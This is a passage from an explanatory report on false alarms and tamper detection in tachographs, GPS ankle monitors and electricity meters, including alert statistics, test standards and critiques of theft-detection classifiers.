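DVSA was more cautious. It accepted Stoneridge's assurance that the tachograph worked correctly despite the message, but noted that its examiners could check this. It would take no action when examiners found the message "in isolation", which left them free to act if they also found another problem, such as a broken seal. It advised drivers who saw the message to make a printout and keep it for roadside checks.

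The agency could not predict how other countries' authorities would treat the message, and a record accepted in Great Britain could have led to a fine in France. JMW's *Error Message on Stoneridge SE5000 transitional smart 2 tachograph devices* (2024), a law firm's note to operators, suggested keeping the affected trucks in Great Britain where possible. It suggested that drivers who had to go abroad carry a copy of the bulletin and print out their duties as they went.

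### When the exonerating witness is the manufacturer

Stoneridge's admission that the algorithms were too sensitive is fairly credible, because the company knows the software as well as anyone and has little reason to invent a defect in its own product. Its assurance that the tachographs otherwise worked deserves more caution, because it protects the company's sales and the customers who had been fined.

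The statement that no tampering had been identified is weaker still. Stoneridge did not say how many events it had examined or describe its analysis. It also referred only to reported cases, and a driver who has interfered with a tachograph is unlikely to ask the manufacturer to investigate. Most reports would therefore come from honest drivers, even if tampering caused a substantial share of all the events.

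Most of the official documents add little independent support. DVSA's bulletin relied on Stoneridge's assurances, so an operator who hands an officer both the letter and the bulletin is presenting evidence from only one source. DVSA's *Approved tachograph centre special notice 02-24* (2024) referred workshops to Stoneridge's guidance. BSI, the German federal agency that certifies the security of such products, used the manufacturer's impact analysis to assess the bug fixes in a later version of the unit, with the original certification as a baseline.

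In February 2024, Stoneridge expected approval of corrected software in early April, but in September it was reporting false acceleration events in version 1619 as well as in 1214. The order of the product's revisions suggests that 1619 was the promised correction. If so, the correction also produced false alarms. *What You Should Know About Tachograph Errors* (2026), a guide published in January by the fleet-services company Eurowag, still listed the "hardware tampering" and satellite messages among known errors.

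The authorities have since ordered workshops to replace both versions because of security vulnerabilities, not false events. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists both as vulnerable, along with software for a model from Stoneridge's competitor Continental. Workshops must update the listed software from 1 September 2026, at the latest at the truck's next periodic inspection. Since these inspections can be two years apart, some trucks may run the old software into 2028.

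This complicates the advice to ignore the alerts, because the software that raised false alarms about honest drivers was also, in some respect, open to attack. The list doesn't describe the weakness or show that anyone exploited it. But an officer can no longer assume that one of these version numbers fully explains an alert, so the speed record and the seals still need checking.

Some errors are easier to detect, because comparing the driver card with the vehicle unit's record exposes them without the manufacturer's help. Backhouse Jones' *Mandatory smart tachograph software updates* (2026), a law firm's notice, describes tachographs that eject the driver card during the day and report that the last card session was not correctly closed. The card then often contains false entries, while the vehicle unit's own record stays accurate. In an example from Eurowag, a card showed uninterrupted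 driving from 01:00 to 11:52 that had never happened. Anyone who read only the card would see what looked like a serious offence.

### California's tests of ankle monitors

A customer ran the best-known tests of ankle monitors, and the manufacturer disputed them. California had used devices from two vendors, 3M and Satellite Tracking of People, since 2008. The 3M devices covered about half the state. IRE's *Parolee GPS ankle monitors* (2013), a summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 4,000 people wore them, all high-risk sex offenders or gang members.

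Brookings dates the tests to 2011, but the state's court papers, quoted by CBS News' *I-Team*, place them between February and April 2012. The 3M devices failed 46 of 102 tests. Batteries died early, cases cracked, and some reported positions were off by as much as three miles. Tamper alerts also failed. The state replaced the devices with the other vendor's.

The same model could therefore miss real tampering and make an innocent wearer look evasive when a battery died early. The count of 46 failures doesn't separate missed tampering from early battery failure.

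3M argued that the devices had failed to collect data only when the testers were inside "a home, hotel, airplane or other building", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alarming ankle monitor findings*. That may be a fair defence of the hardware, since buildings block satellite signals, but it does not help an agency much, because wearers spend most of their time indoors. The testers had also found that wearers could disappear from the system by covering the device with foil or by going inside, so an officer could not tell from the gap which had happened. A probation worker in Massachusetts, which used the same make, told a judge there that staff sometimes never learn whether poor coverage or the offender blocked the signal.

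The Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules state GPS contract expansion violated bidding laws* (2013) reports that the test results persuaded a Sacramento judge that the state could reject 3M's low bid for a $51 million statewide contract. The results did not persuade him that the 3M devices already in use created a public emergency, and he found that the state should not have given the existing work to another firm without competitive bidding.

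The state also asked the court to seal parts of the report, including the nine categories of test that the devices had failed and the fact that buildings block their signals. *Tests found major flaws in parolee GPS monitoring devices*, a page from ACSOL, which campaigns for people on sex offender registers, quotes the newspaper's account of the state's reasons. These included concerns that the results could show criminals how to avoid tracking and could "give parole violators grounds to appeal convictions". The second reason is troubling because a parolee accused because of a gap in the tracking data would have needed this evidence.

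### A standard with pass criteria

3M and California were arguing partly about what should count as a failure. The National Institute of Justice's 2016 standard defines failure in advance. The institute had an independent laboratory validate the standard's tests, and the director of California's GPS programme sat on the committee that wrote them.

Two of the compulsory tests concern the strap. In the cutting test, the laboratory cuts through five new straps, one after another, with a guillotine paper cutter. The device must record each cut within five seconds, and the data centre must receive the report within a further three minutes. The model fails if any one of the five attempts fails.

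The stretching test applies a force of 245 newtons to the strap, roughly the weight of 25 kilograms, for five minutes. The strap must not come away from the device, and its circumference must not grow by more than 5%, or 10% if the strap has no fixed adjustment steps. The laboratory then increases the force until the strap comes away or stretches beyond that limit, at which point the device must send an alert. The testers must also verify that the device records no event before then, so the test covers both false and missed alarms.

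Passing the cutting test is limited evidence that a device detects cuts reliably. A model that missed one cut in ten would still detect all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Detecting five cuts out of five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 45%. The stretching test is even less likely to reveal false alarms, because it lasts minutes and people wear the devices for months. A device that raised one false strap alert a month would almost certainly pass, and an agency with 1,000 of them would receive more than 30 false alerts a day. Testing new straps also doesn't show how straps perform after they have cracked with age.

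An optional test checks whether a device can distinguish interference from an innocent loss of signal. The laboratory places two devices in a screened room, cuts off the satellite signal to both and wraps only one in foil. Within five minutes, the wrapped device must report possible shielding, and the other must report only that it has lost its position. The jamming tests, also optional, apply the same principle.

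In this optional test, the tester knows the true cause of the signal loss because they created it, which is almost never the case in the field. But the unwrapped device represents only one kind of innocent signal loss, in a room where the mobile connection still works. Someone in a steel-framed warehouse is surrounded by metal and may have no mobile connection either, so a device that passes the test could still wrongly report foil wrapping there.

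The standard is also voluntary, so manufacturers and agencies are free to ignore it. The National Institute of Justice's *Publication of Offender Tracking System Standard, NIJ Standard-1004.00* (2016) shows that the institute was still working out how to assess conformity when it published the tests. The institute's *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision* (2024) warns that agencies increasingly ask for high-security straps, which would not conform to the standard. An agency that buys them can't use the standard's pass criteria as evidence that its alerts are reliable.

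### Electricity meters and irregular currents

An electricity meter can also be badly wrong when nobody has tampered with it. In 2016, researchers at the University of Twente and the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences published tests of electronic meters of the kind then installed in Dutch homes. They connected nine meters, made between 2004 and 2014, to loads that included heaters, energy-saving lamps, LED lamps and dimmers, and compared the readings with the energy the loads had actually used. The errors ranged from −32% to +582%, equivalent to readings of 0.68 to 6.82 kWh for every kilowatt-hour consumed.

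Lamps on a dimmer caused the largest errors. A dimmer switches the current on and off very quickly, so the lamps draw it in short, steep pulses instead of a smooth wave. The meters that read too high used a Rogowski coil, a sensor whose output voltage depends on how fast the current changes:

V = M × dI/dt

Here M is a constant of the coil and dI/dt is the rate of change of the current. The meter must reconstruct the current from this voltage. A steep pulse produces a very high voltage for a very short time, and if the electronics can't follow it, the reconstructed current is wrong. The meters that read too low used Hall-effect sensors instead. All of them met the legal requirements, which did not include tests with pulses like these.

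The Dutch grid operators replied that the laboratory loads did not represent an ordinary household. This objection concerns how often the error occurs and how much it adds to a bill, not whether it exists. Suppose a household uses 10 kWh a day, including 0.2 kWh for dimmed lamps, and the meter measures everything else correctly. An error of +582% on the lamps adds 1.16 kWh, making the daily total about 12% too high, which is a serious overcharge but far below 582%. A household without dimmers might see no error.

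The Twente group later found large errors with an ordinary adjustable-speed water pump, which weakened the objection but did not show how often such errors occur. European measurement institutes then ran a joint project to develop meter tests based on the irregular currents that real appliances draw.

The low readings matter most when a utility suspects theft. If a pump or a solar inverter disturbed a meter for much of the day, the customer's recorded consumption could fall enough to look like a partial bypass. The utility might then remove the meter and test it with a smooth current, as the older approval tests did. The meter would pass, and the result would count against the customer unless someone repeated the test with the appliances from that home.

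## Alarm counts and error rates in the field

Unlike laboratory tests, records from devices in daily use can show how often false alarms occur. To calculate a rate, an agency needs to know how many devices it monitors, how many tamper alerts they raised over a given period and what caused each alert. Agencies usually know the first two, but none of the ankle monitor programmes described below has published a verified cause for every alert.

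### What an alert total contains

Massachusetts has published one of the fuller official counts. The state's monitoring centre received 958,384 GPS alerts between July 2018 and June 2020, according to the State Auditor's performance audit, *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021). Although 15,157 people wore a GPS device at some point in those two years, the caseload in June 2019 was only 4,170, according to the Massachusetts Probation Service's *FY 2024 Annual Report*. At that caseload, the average device raised an alert about every three days.

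The centre sorts alerts into three tiers. Tier 1 covers parted straps, other tamper alerts and entry into a forbidden zone. Tier 2 covers low batteries, missed curfews and devices that fail to call in. A device should call every hour, and an alert appears if it still has not called 90 minutes after a missed call. Tier 3 covers technical conditions, such as an unplugged base station in the wearer's home, or 20 minutes of movement within an hour without a satellite signal. Tier 3 made up 59% of all alerts. Tiers 1 and 2 together produced 392,971 alerts, or about one per device every eight days.

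The centre's protocol defines a Tier 1 strap alert, one of the most serious in the system, as a strap that the offender has compromised or removed. It also lists a new installation or a change of equipment as possible causes, so a probation officer can trigger the alert by fitting a replacement device.

The audit's description of GPS monitoring also mentions about 2,300 alerts a day, but this figure probably includes alerts from breath-alcohol devices. The centre received 958,384 GPS alerts over 731 days, or about 1,311 a day. Adding the 605,425 breath-alcohol alerts raises the average to 2,139. The state's web page *Learn about the Electronic Monitoring Program*, last updated in 2024, gives a similar combined figure of over 2,100 a day. Using 2,300 for GPS alone would overstate the number of GPS alerts by about 75%.

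In the Associated Press article *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked*, Caruso and Riccardi collected figures from 21 American agencies for April 2013. The agencies had logged 256,408 alarms for 26,343 people, or 9.7 per person in the month. That is about one every three days, as in Massachusetts, but the match may be a coincidence because each agency chose which conditions would raise an alarm. Caruso and Riccardi write that the alarms were often caused by nothing worse than a dead battery, lost satellite contact or someone getting home late from work.

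### Tamper alerts on their own

CBS News' *Startling Number Of House-Arrestees Escape GPS Ankle Bracelets* gives a much smaller number. In one year in the late 2010s, the Massachusetts Probation Service reported 477 "tamper alerts" and confirmed that 124 came from bracelets that someone had cut off. The article gives no cause for the other 353.

The 477 can hardly include every strap alert. The Massachusetts Probation Service lists 900 warrants for strap alerts in fiscal year 2021, counting only those its staff issued outside court hours. Staff try to resolve an alert before they issue a warrant, so there must have been more alerts than warrants. Unless strap alerts became far more common in the years between, the 477 probably reflects a narrower definition, or some alerts were sorted out before the count.

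The warrants also show which problems staff could not resolve by other means. In the year to June 2024 the service issued 4,097 warrants, including 1,570 after missed or failed alcohol tests. About half of the remaining 2,527 concerned a device that had lost its charge (1,280). The rest concerned straps (451), curfews (228), forbidden zones (118), failed connections (74) and a mixed category (376). These categories overlap because the service's definition of a failed connection includes wearers who let the battery die.

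Strap warrants fell from 966 to 451 within a year. The service credits better communication, including video calls in which staff look at the strap before deciding on a warrant. Seeing the strap intact on the ankle is much better evidence than hearing about it over the phone. The fall suggests that many earlier warrants were for people still wearing their devices, though the number of strap alerts may have fallen too.

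The service rescinded only ten of the 4,097 warrants (0.24%), but this is not an error rate. Staff can rescind a warrant because the wearer has since complied, even if the original alert was right. Warrants also lapse at 11 a.m. on the next court day, so a mistaken one may expire before anyone corrects it.

The Massachusetts Probation Service has since moved about 3,500 wearers to new devices with longer battery life. Early results include fewer alerts and fewer warrants, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*. The warrant totals are weak evidence of improvement so far. The 41% fall in warrants since 2023 implies about 3,750 in 2025, roughly 8% fewer than in 2024, but the number of people on GPS fell by about the same proportion, from over 3,600 to 3,302.

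### Location alerts and wearers who were at home

An ankle monitor can be intact and firmly attached and still report the wrong position. This appears to have happened in the early 2020s to Michael Matthews, who was awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, on charges that included murder. The court had confined him to his brother's home. WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population, Electronic Monitoring System May Produce* covers his case.

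A sheriff's report based on GPS data listed 15 times Matthews had supposedly left the house. Because of earlier alerts, his brother had put a camera in the basement where Matthews slept, and it recorded him there during seven of the 15. In one recording he was asleep in a chair, and in another he was running on a treadmill. His lawyer says she presented the videos at a hearing in December and the judge refused to view them. Matthews spent more than three months in jail before a prosecutor acknowledged evidence that "directly contradicts" the allegations and asked for his return to home monitoring.

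Sheriff's deputies had earlier suspected Matthews of tampering. They tested the monitor in the basement and found it worked properly, which in his lawyer's view made the later allegations look legitimate. But a short test can easily miss an intermittent error. On one trip, Matthews allegedly crossed the street, went through a neighbour's backyard and returned, all within four minutes. The signal quality dropped from high to medium at the point farthest from the house. A specialist in geographic data at DePaul University thought this looked like drift, a temporary error in the calculated position.

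The other eight allegations are unresolved. The camera system deletes recordings after 30 days, and the lawyer says Matthews could have supplied more footage if he had known of the allegations in time. Seven recordings of one man in one basement can't provide an error rate for a programme with 2,500 wearers.

A base station in the home can prevent this kind of error. In a brief to the state's highest court, the Massachusetts Probation Service (2019) explains that some wearers have one, and that the ankle device switches from satellite positioning to radio contact with the base station when it comes within 50 to 100 feet of it. A wearer asleep in a basement therefore registers as being at home even if satellite reception is poor.

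Los Angeles County had about 4,900 prohibited areas, roughly one per square mile, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. A probation officer said that a ride on one metro line would set off ten alerts as the train passed schools. He called these useless alerts "false positives", although the devices had reported the wearer's position correctly. Better hardware would not have reduced their number, but a rule that ignored people passing through on a train might have.

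In November 2013 the county told its supplier, Sentinel Offender Services, that one in four devices was faulty, with either too many false alarms or a defective battery. Sentinel blamed poor officer training and wearers who did not charge their devices properly. The county's figure is a share of devices and includes battery defects, so it doesn't show what share of tamper alerts were false.

### Why programmes cannot state a false alarm rate

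| Programme and period | People monitored | Alerts | What counted as an alert | How anyone established the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, July 2018 to June 2020 | 15,157 over the period | 958,384 | Any GPS alert, from a cut strap to an unplugged base station | Auditors checked procedure, not cause |
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | 26,343 | 256,408 | Whatever each agency logged | No common method |
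| Tennessee, ten months, audited in 2012 | 68 | 11,347 | All alerts, including curfew and zone violations | Officers cleared or confirmed about 20% |
| Massachusetts, one year in the late 2010s | Nearly 8,000 | 477 | "Tamper alerts" | Staff confirmed 124 cut bracelets |
| Cook County, one wearer | 1 | 15 | Leaving home without permission | Home video covered seven |

Staff at a monitoring centre can often decide whether to act on an alert without knowing what caused it. If a wearer answers the phone and walks to a window, and the signal comes back, the alert is over. Staff then have little reason to find out whether the building, the mobile network or a piece of foil had blocked the signal.

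Official categories can also leave the cause unclear. CBS News' *Mass. Judge Says GPS Bracelets Are Flawed* reports more than 5,400 warrants in Massachusetts in 2014 for violations, curfew or being "unavailable for monitoring". The last category could describe a wearer who has absconded or one whose device has broken down. Judge Heidi Brieger called a hearing on the system because equipment problems were putting people in jail.

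The state's auditors drew a random sample of 60 alerts from Tiers 1 and 2 and read the case notes to see whether staff had taken the required steps, such as contacting the wearer and the probation officer. Staff can take all of those steps without learning why the alert occurred. The sample is also small even for checking whether staff followed procedure. If all 60 alerts passed, staff could still have mishandled up to nearly 5% of the 392,971 alerts, or about 19,000, at the 95% confidence level.

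Outsiders have even less data. *E-Carceration* (2025), a study of GPS monitoring in Massachusetts by the advocacy group Citizens for Juvenile Justice, attributes this to the state's reliance on private vendors, which makes it hard for agencies to collect data and share them with the public. The group wants agencies to adopt standard procedures for collecting and publishing data. These would help measure false alarms only if staff also recorded the verified cause of each alarm, or marked it "unresolved".

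### How to count unresolved alerts

The estimated share of tamper alerts caused by tampering depends heavily on how the analyst treats unresolved cases, as in the 477 alerts from Massachusetts.

| Treatment of the 353 unresolved alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts due to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as faults or other innocent causes | 124 ÷ 477 | 26% |
| Count them as tampering | 477 ÷ 477 | 100% |
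| Leave them out | 124 ÷ 124 | 100% |

Excluding the unresolved alerts gives the same result as counting them all as tampering, because the published figures include no confirmed innocent alerts. Tampering is also easier to confirm than a false alert, because a cut bracelet is physical evidence, while a false strap alert leaves only an intact strap. Innocent alerts are therefore probably more common among the 353 unresolved alerts than among those staff resolved.

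The same figures put an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If all 353 tamper alerts were false and each came from a different person, about 4.5% of the nearly 8,000 wearers triggered one that year. The rate for strap alerts could be higher if the service had already resolved some of them before counting the 477.

An agency could narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the 353 alerts. Suppose it investigated 50 thoroughly and found tampering in ten. The best estimate for the whole group would be 20%, or about 71 alerts, which would put the share of tampering among all 477 at about 41%. Allowing for the small sample, the 95% range would run from roughly 34% to 50%, compared with 26% to 100% without the investigations. Investigators would have to start before the strap is discarded or any video of the wearer is deleted.

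### How staff come to ignore alerts

According to Caruso and Riccardi, Delaware's 31 field officers handled 514 alarms a day in April 2013, or about 17 each. At ten minutes per alarm, that would take an officer nearly three hours a day. In Los Angeles County, officers received as many as 1,000 alerts a day and routinely ignored or even deleted them, according to the Associated Press' *Most GPS anklet alerts bombarding probation officers are ignored in LA*. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so an officer who skips one usually suffers no consequences and has less reason to open the next.

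The Tennessee audit found that officers had neither cleared nor confirmed 80% of the 11,347 alerts from 68 people. Thousands of those alerts concerned wearers who had left home without permission or entered forbidden places. Staffing was part of the problem. Officers supervised an average of 40 people each, while a professional association recommends 25, and budget cuts had closed the centre that used to screen alarms around the clock.

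Agencies under this pressure often filter their alerts, which can hide serious violations. In Syracuse, New York, federal probation officers asked the monitoring company to contact them only about alerts that lasted more than five minutes. They missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from one defendant, David Renz, including the one he set off by removing his bracelet. He then committed a rape and a murder. Orange County, Florida, stopped all real-time notifications except those for attempts to remove the device. Nobody acted when Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial, broke his curfew 53 times in a month. Prosecutors accused him of killing a witness during one of those violations.

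The five-minute rule was meant for harmless alerts, such as lost signals, but it also applied to alerts for removed bracelets. Orange County kept the removal alerts but in practice stopped enforcing curfews.

In Syracuse, a later review found that Renz's device had sent several tamper alerts in the weeks before he removed it. Officers had not inspected the equipment or recorded the alerts in his file. The only response was from an officer who assumed Renz was to blame and told him to "stop messing with the transmitter". Because no one examined the device, a defective strap would also have gone unnoticed.

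Colorado had no such filter in the case that Caruso and Riccardi describe, yet an officer took five days to check on a parolee after a tamper alert. By the time officers issued an arrest warrant, the man had killed two people, according to the authorities. The state then began requiring officers to respond to tamper alerts within two hours. With about 15,000 alerts a month among them, the 212 officers can at least use such a deadline to decide which to open first.

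These cases became known because of the crimes that followed, so they don't show how often an ignored alert leads to violence. Acting on every alert also does harm. Boston 25 News' *Ankle bracelet breakdown* describes a man on probation who was at home, as the court required, when the monitoring centre rang to say it had lost his signal. He went outside to try to restore it, and police arrested him within hours.

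### Tachograph fraud at the roadside

Tachograph statistics usually count what officers find when they stop and inspect trucks. *‘Undetectable’ tacho cheating by foreign operators*, a trade-press article in Transport Operator, reports that DVSA carried out 223,000 roadside checks from April 2016 to March 2017 and found 440 tachograph offences in foreign vehicles. DVSA suspected that another 400 foreign trucks had manipulated equipment, but the fraud was too sophisticated for it to prove.

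If none of the 400 suspected trucks had manipulated equipment, there were 440 cases in 223,000 checks, or 0.20%. If all of them had, the rate was 0.38%. Leaving them out also gives 0.20%, because they are such a small share of the checks. How these trucks are counted matters more for judging the examiners' suspicions. If each offence involved a different truck, the examiners were right about 52% to 100% of the 840 trucks they singled out.

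In explaining the 400 cases, DVSA assumes that there was a fraud to prove. A failing motion sensor can also produce a strange record, and an examiner who searches such a truck will find no hidden device. An unsuccessful search is therefore consistent with both a well-hidden manipulation and a malfunction.

The figures have other limits. The 223,000 checks presumably included British trucks, so the percentages understate the rate among foreign ones. If a quarter of the checked vehicles were foreign, that rate would be between 0.8% and 1.5%. The count excludes offences the police detected. The article also attributes 467 offences to Polish drivers, which is more than the 440 it gives for all foreign vehicles, so the two numbers probably cover different offences or periods. Detections had risen by 21% in a year, which could reflect more fraud or better detection.

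The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) estimates that 3% of the trucks checked in the European Union were misusing or manipulating their tachographs. The estimate relies on several assumptions and is based on about 300,000 recording equipment offences that member states reported from nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008. But one truck can account for several offences, and the category includes driving without a card or with somebody else's card.

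European associations of police and roadside inspectors told the Commission informally that magnets and other signal-altering devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences. That share of the reported total would be 90,000 offences, or one for every hundred checks. The associations also estimated that misuse of driver cards made up about 40% of tachograph fraud. A driver who borrows a colleague's card creates a false record without altering the device, so these cases don't belong in an estimate of how often people interfere with the equipment.

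The Commission then used the results from checked trucks to estimate offence rates for the whole fleet. Officers tend to stop trucks that look suspicious, so it assumed that breaches of the rules on driving and rest times were about twice as common in checked trucks as in the fleet. This reduced the detected rate of 9% to an estimate of 5%. For tachograph offences it made a smaller reduction, to 2%, because officers miss many of them at the roadside. The Commission called these figures assumptions, and it had no random sample of trucks to test them against.

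The Commission's vehicle numbers are inconsistent. It equated 5% of the fleet with 180,000 vehicles and 2% with 45,000, which would imply fleets of 3.6 million and 2.25 million. Elsewhere in the same document, it says around six million vehicles have tachographs, and 2% of that would be 120,000.

The Commission also cited an informal figure that British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of roadside checks. DVSA's later rate for foreign vehicles is at least 25 times lower, even counting all 400 suspected trucks. A real decline that large within a few years is hard to believe. More likely, the earlier figure came from checks on trucks that officers already suspected, or it covered a wider range of offences.

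Stopping trucks at random would remove the bias towards suspicious vehicles, but officers would still miss some manipulation. The Commission says the hidden devices and the motion sensors are hard to reach and so hard to see at the roadside, though a workshop can find them.

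## Finding electricity theft in consumption data

The flags described earlier come from sensors in the meter, so someone who diverts the supply before it reaches the meter may not trigger any. Utilities therefore also look for theft in consumption figures. These can reveal non-technical loss, which is electricity delivered but not billed. Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues (2017), in *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?*, list its causes as including faulty meters, billing errors, tampering, bypasses and bribed meter readers. They write that theft causes most non-technical loss in practice, and that the loss can reach 40% of the electricity distributed in countries such as Brazil and India.

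### The energy balance

A utility can install a meter at the transformer that supplies a group of customers and compare its reading with the total from the customers' own meters. Part of the difference is technical loss, mainly energy that the cables turn into heat. The rest is non-technical loss:

N = S − B − L

Here S is the supply measured at the transformer, B is the billed consumption and L is the estimated technical loss.

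Suppose a transformer delivers 1,000 kWh to 50 customers in a day. Their meters record 900 kWh, and engineers estimate the technical loss at 40 kWh. The missing 60 kWh could have very different explanations.

| What happened | Why 60 kWh is missing |
|---|---|
| One customer bypassed the meter | A workshop takes 60 kWh that no meter records |
| Six customers interfered with their meters | Each meter records 10 kWh too little |
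| A bakery's three-phase meter stopped measuring one phase | The bakery uses 180 kWh, spread evenly over the phases, and the meter records 120 |
| The utility's network records are wrong | A shop that uses 60 kWh is on this transformer, but the records list it under the next one |

The utility can check the last explanation at the next transformer. If it is right, customers there will appear to have used 60 kWh more than that transformer supplied. Glauner and colleagues point out that the energy balance requires knowing how the network is connected, and that these connections change quickly in the countries with the most theft. Enlit World's *Combatting fraud and theft in the smart grid*, an article promoting a vendor's metering system, says that many network operators have outdated records or none.

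Measurement error can also hide small thefts. If the transformer's meter reads 1% high, it adds 10 kWh to the missing energy, as much as one of the six customers in the table diverts. The technical loss is also uncertain, because heating rises with the square of the current. A cable that carries 50 amperes for half the day and 150 for the other half loses 25% more energy than one that carries a steady 100, although both deliver the same total.

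Comparing many days can narrow the search. If the bakery's meter always records two thirds of the true consumption, the missing energy is half of what the meter records, so it rises on busy days and disappears when the bakery is closed. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that automates this comparison by calculating the loss from an "observer" meter and looking for customers whose readings correlate with that loss. The utility needs many readings because neighbours tend to use more electricity at the same times.

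A correlation can identify the meter without showing the cause, because a customer who diverts a third of the supply around the meter produces the same ratio as the bakery's failed phase. Theft can also reverse the relationship. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a customer in Zhejiang province, China, whose recorded consumption was lower when more energy was missing in his area, which suggests that he diverted more on some days than on others. The losses steadied after inspectors caught him. But a meter with an intermittent fault could produce the same pattern until somebody replaced it.

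### From consumption history to inspection list

To decide whom to inspect, a utility can train a classifier, a program that learns from past inspections which customers tend to cause losses. Coma-Puig and Carmona (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection*, describe one they developed with Naturgy, a utility with about four million electricity customers in Spain.

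Some inputs compare a customer's recent consumption with their own past consumption, such as the last six months with the six before. Others compare it with that of similar customers over the same period. The system also uses the results of earlier visits, the customer's town, local income and unemployment, and whether the customer threatened a technician.

The labels the program learns from come from technicians' visits. Technicians record fraud, an "incident" (a malfunction without fraud), a correct installation, or an unknown result if they could not check the meter. The system treats both fraud and incidents as positive examples because the company loses energy in either case. It treats correct installations as negative examples and leaves unknown results unlabelled, although the researchers think many of them probably involve losses.

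The program then scores every customer, and the company visits those with the highest scores, with some adjustments, such as skipping customers it visited recently. The results of the visits become labels for the next round. A high score therefore means that a customer resembles others who caused losses, whether through theft or a broken meter.

In a later version, described in *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection*, Coma-Puig and Carmona (2020) score customers by the amount of energy the company can expect to recover, not by probability. They found that this recovered more energy and led the program to learn more reliable patterns. Suppose one customer has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 20,000 kWh and another has an 80% chance of causing a loss of 1,000 kWh. The expected losses are 2,000 and 800 kWh, so the first customer ranks higher, although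 the second is much more likely to have caused a loss. This ranking makes sense for a utility with few technicians, but reading it as a measure of guilt would put these two customers in the wrong order.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

Many researchers test their classifiers on a public dataset from the State Grid Corporation of China, a state-owned utility. It contains the daily consumption of 42,372 customers over 1,035 days, from January 2014 to October 2016, and labels 3,615 of them (8.5%) as thieves. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, who used the data in a 2018 paper, do not explain on the release page how the company decided who was a thief. The labels have no category for faulty meters. According to *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* (2020), about a quarter of the readings are missing, and the data do not show when each theft took place. A researcher therefore can't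 tell whether an unusual month in a thief's record falls within the period of theft.

*An efficient electricity theft detection based on deep learning*, published in 2025, reports an accuracy of 97% on these data. Accuracy is the share of all customers that a program classifies correctly. A program that classified every customer in the dataset as honest would detect no theft but still be 91.5% accurate.

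Two measures from the first section are more useful. One is the predictive value of a flag, which researchers in this field call precision. The other is the share of thieves that the program flags, called sensitivity in the first section and recall in this field. The next table uses an illustrative group of 10,000 customers, including 145 thieves.

| Program | Thieves flagged | Honest customers flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
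|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.6% | None to calculate | 0% |
| Flags 500 customers | 100 | 400 | 95.6% | 20% | 69% |

The second program is less accurate, but it is the only one a utility could use. Glauner and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a real example, a neural network with an accuracy of 87%, a precision of 65% and a recall of 29%. For these figures to hold, about 15% of the customers in the test must have been positive cases, so flagging nobody would have given an accuracy of 85%, only two points lower.

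A high precision can also mislead if the test data contain too many thieves. *A stacking ensemble with Pareto optimization for scalable electricity theft detection* (Rahaman and Idris, 2026) combines four programs and tests them on the State Grid data by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. It reports a precision of 92.9%, a recall of 96.2% and an accuracy of 94.4%.

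The paper states that each test kept the original proportion of thieves, but its figures don't match this. With 8.5% thieves, the reported precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 99%. The reported accuracy of 94.4% fits a test in which half of the customers were thieves. In such a test, the program would have wrongly flagged about 7.4% of honest customers. At the same error rates, precision would fall to about 55% if 8.5% of customers were thieves, and to 16% if 1.45% were, the share in Hu and colleagues' data from Zhejiang.

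Rahaman and Idris also report a test that did keep the original share of thieves, and its results were worse than this calculation predicts. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as a utility works down the ranked list, was 0.274, compared with about 0.085 for a random ranking. The ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen thief scored higher than a randomly chosen honest customer, was 0.717, compared with 0.987 in cross-validation.

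Changing the proportion of thieves does not by itself alter that probability, so something else must have made the first test easier. The test may have included artificial thieves, which the researchers generated by interpolating between real ones to balance the training data. A program recognises these more easily if it has already learned from similar examples. But the researchers write that they used artificial thieves only in training, which leaves the balanced figures unexplained.

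### Tests with invented thieves

Other researchers use only simulated theft cases. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) took readings from 200 Irish smart meters whose owners were all honest and applied formulas to them to create theft cases, ending up with more malicious records than honest ones. *EnThM* (2026) inserted anomalies into its data at random positions and reported 99.79% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

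Tests on simulated theft can show that a program works as designed, but not how well it would find real thieves, who may behave in ways the researchers did not think of. They are even less useful for separating theft from malfunction. If researchers simulate theft by halving every reading, a program that flags all the simulated thieves will also flag a meter whose degraded current sensor halves its signal.

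### What inspectors find

Field inspections are a better test because technicians check the meters of the customers a program has selected. The hit rate is the share of those inspections that confirm a problem.

| Inspections | Hit rate | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Naturgy, customers with a contract | Up to 36% | Fraud or malfunction |
| Naturgy, former customers whose meters are still installed | Over 50% in several campaigns | Fraud or malfunction |
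| Another Spanish utility | Up to 21% | Non-technical loss |
| One Spanish region, all visits with a result | About 3.4% | Non-technical loss |
| State Grid in Hangzhou, August 2019 | 15% (3 of 20) | Theft |

The Spanish figures come from Coma-Puig and Carmona. The 3.4% is based on about 10,500 cases of loss and almost 300,000 visits that found none. It covers many kinds of visit, so it is only a rough baseline, but the best campaigns were still far more productive. The researchers acknowledge that the system did not consistently achieve very successful campaigns.

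Even at a hit rate of 36%, nearly two out of three visits found no loss. Because malfunctions count as hits, the share of visits that found fraud was probably below 36%. If a quarter of the hits were malfunctions, for example, 27% of visits would have found fraud.

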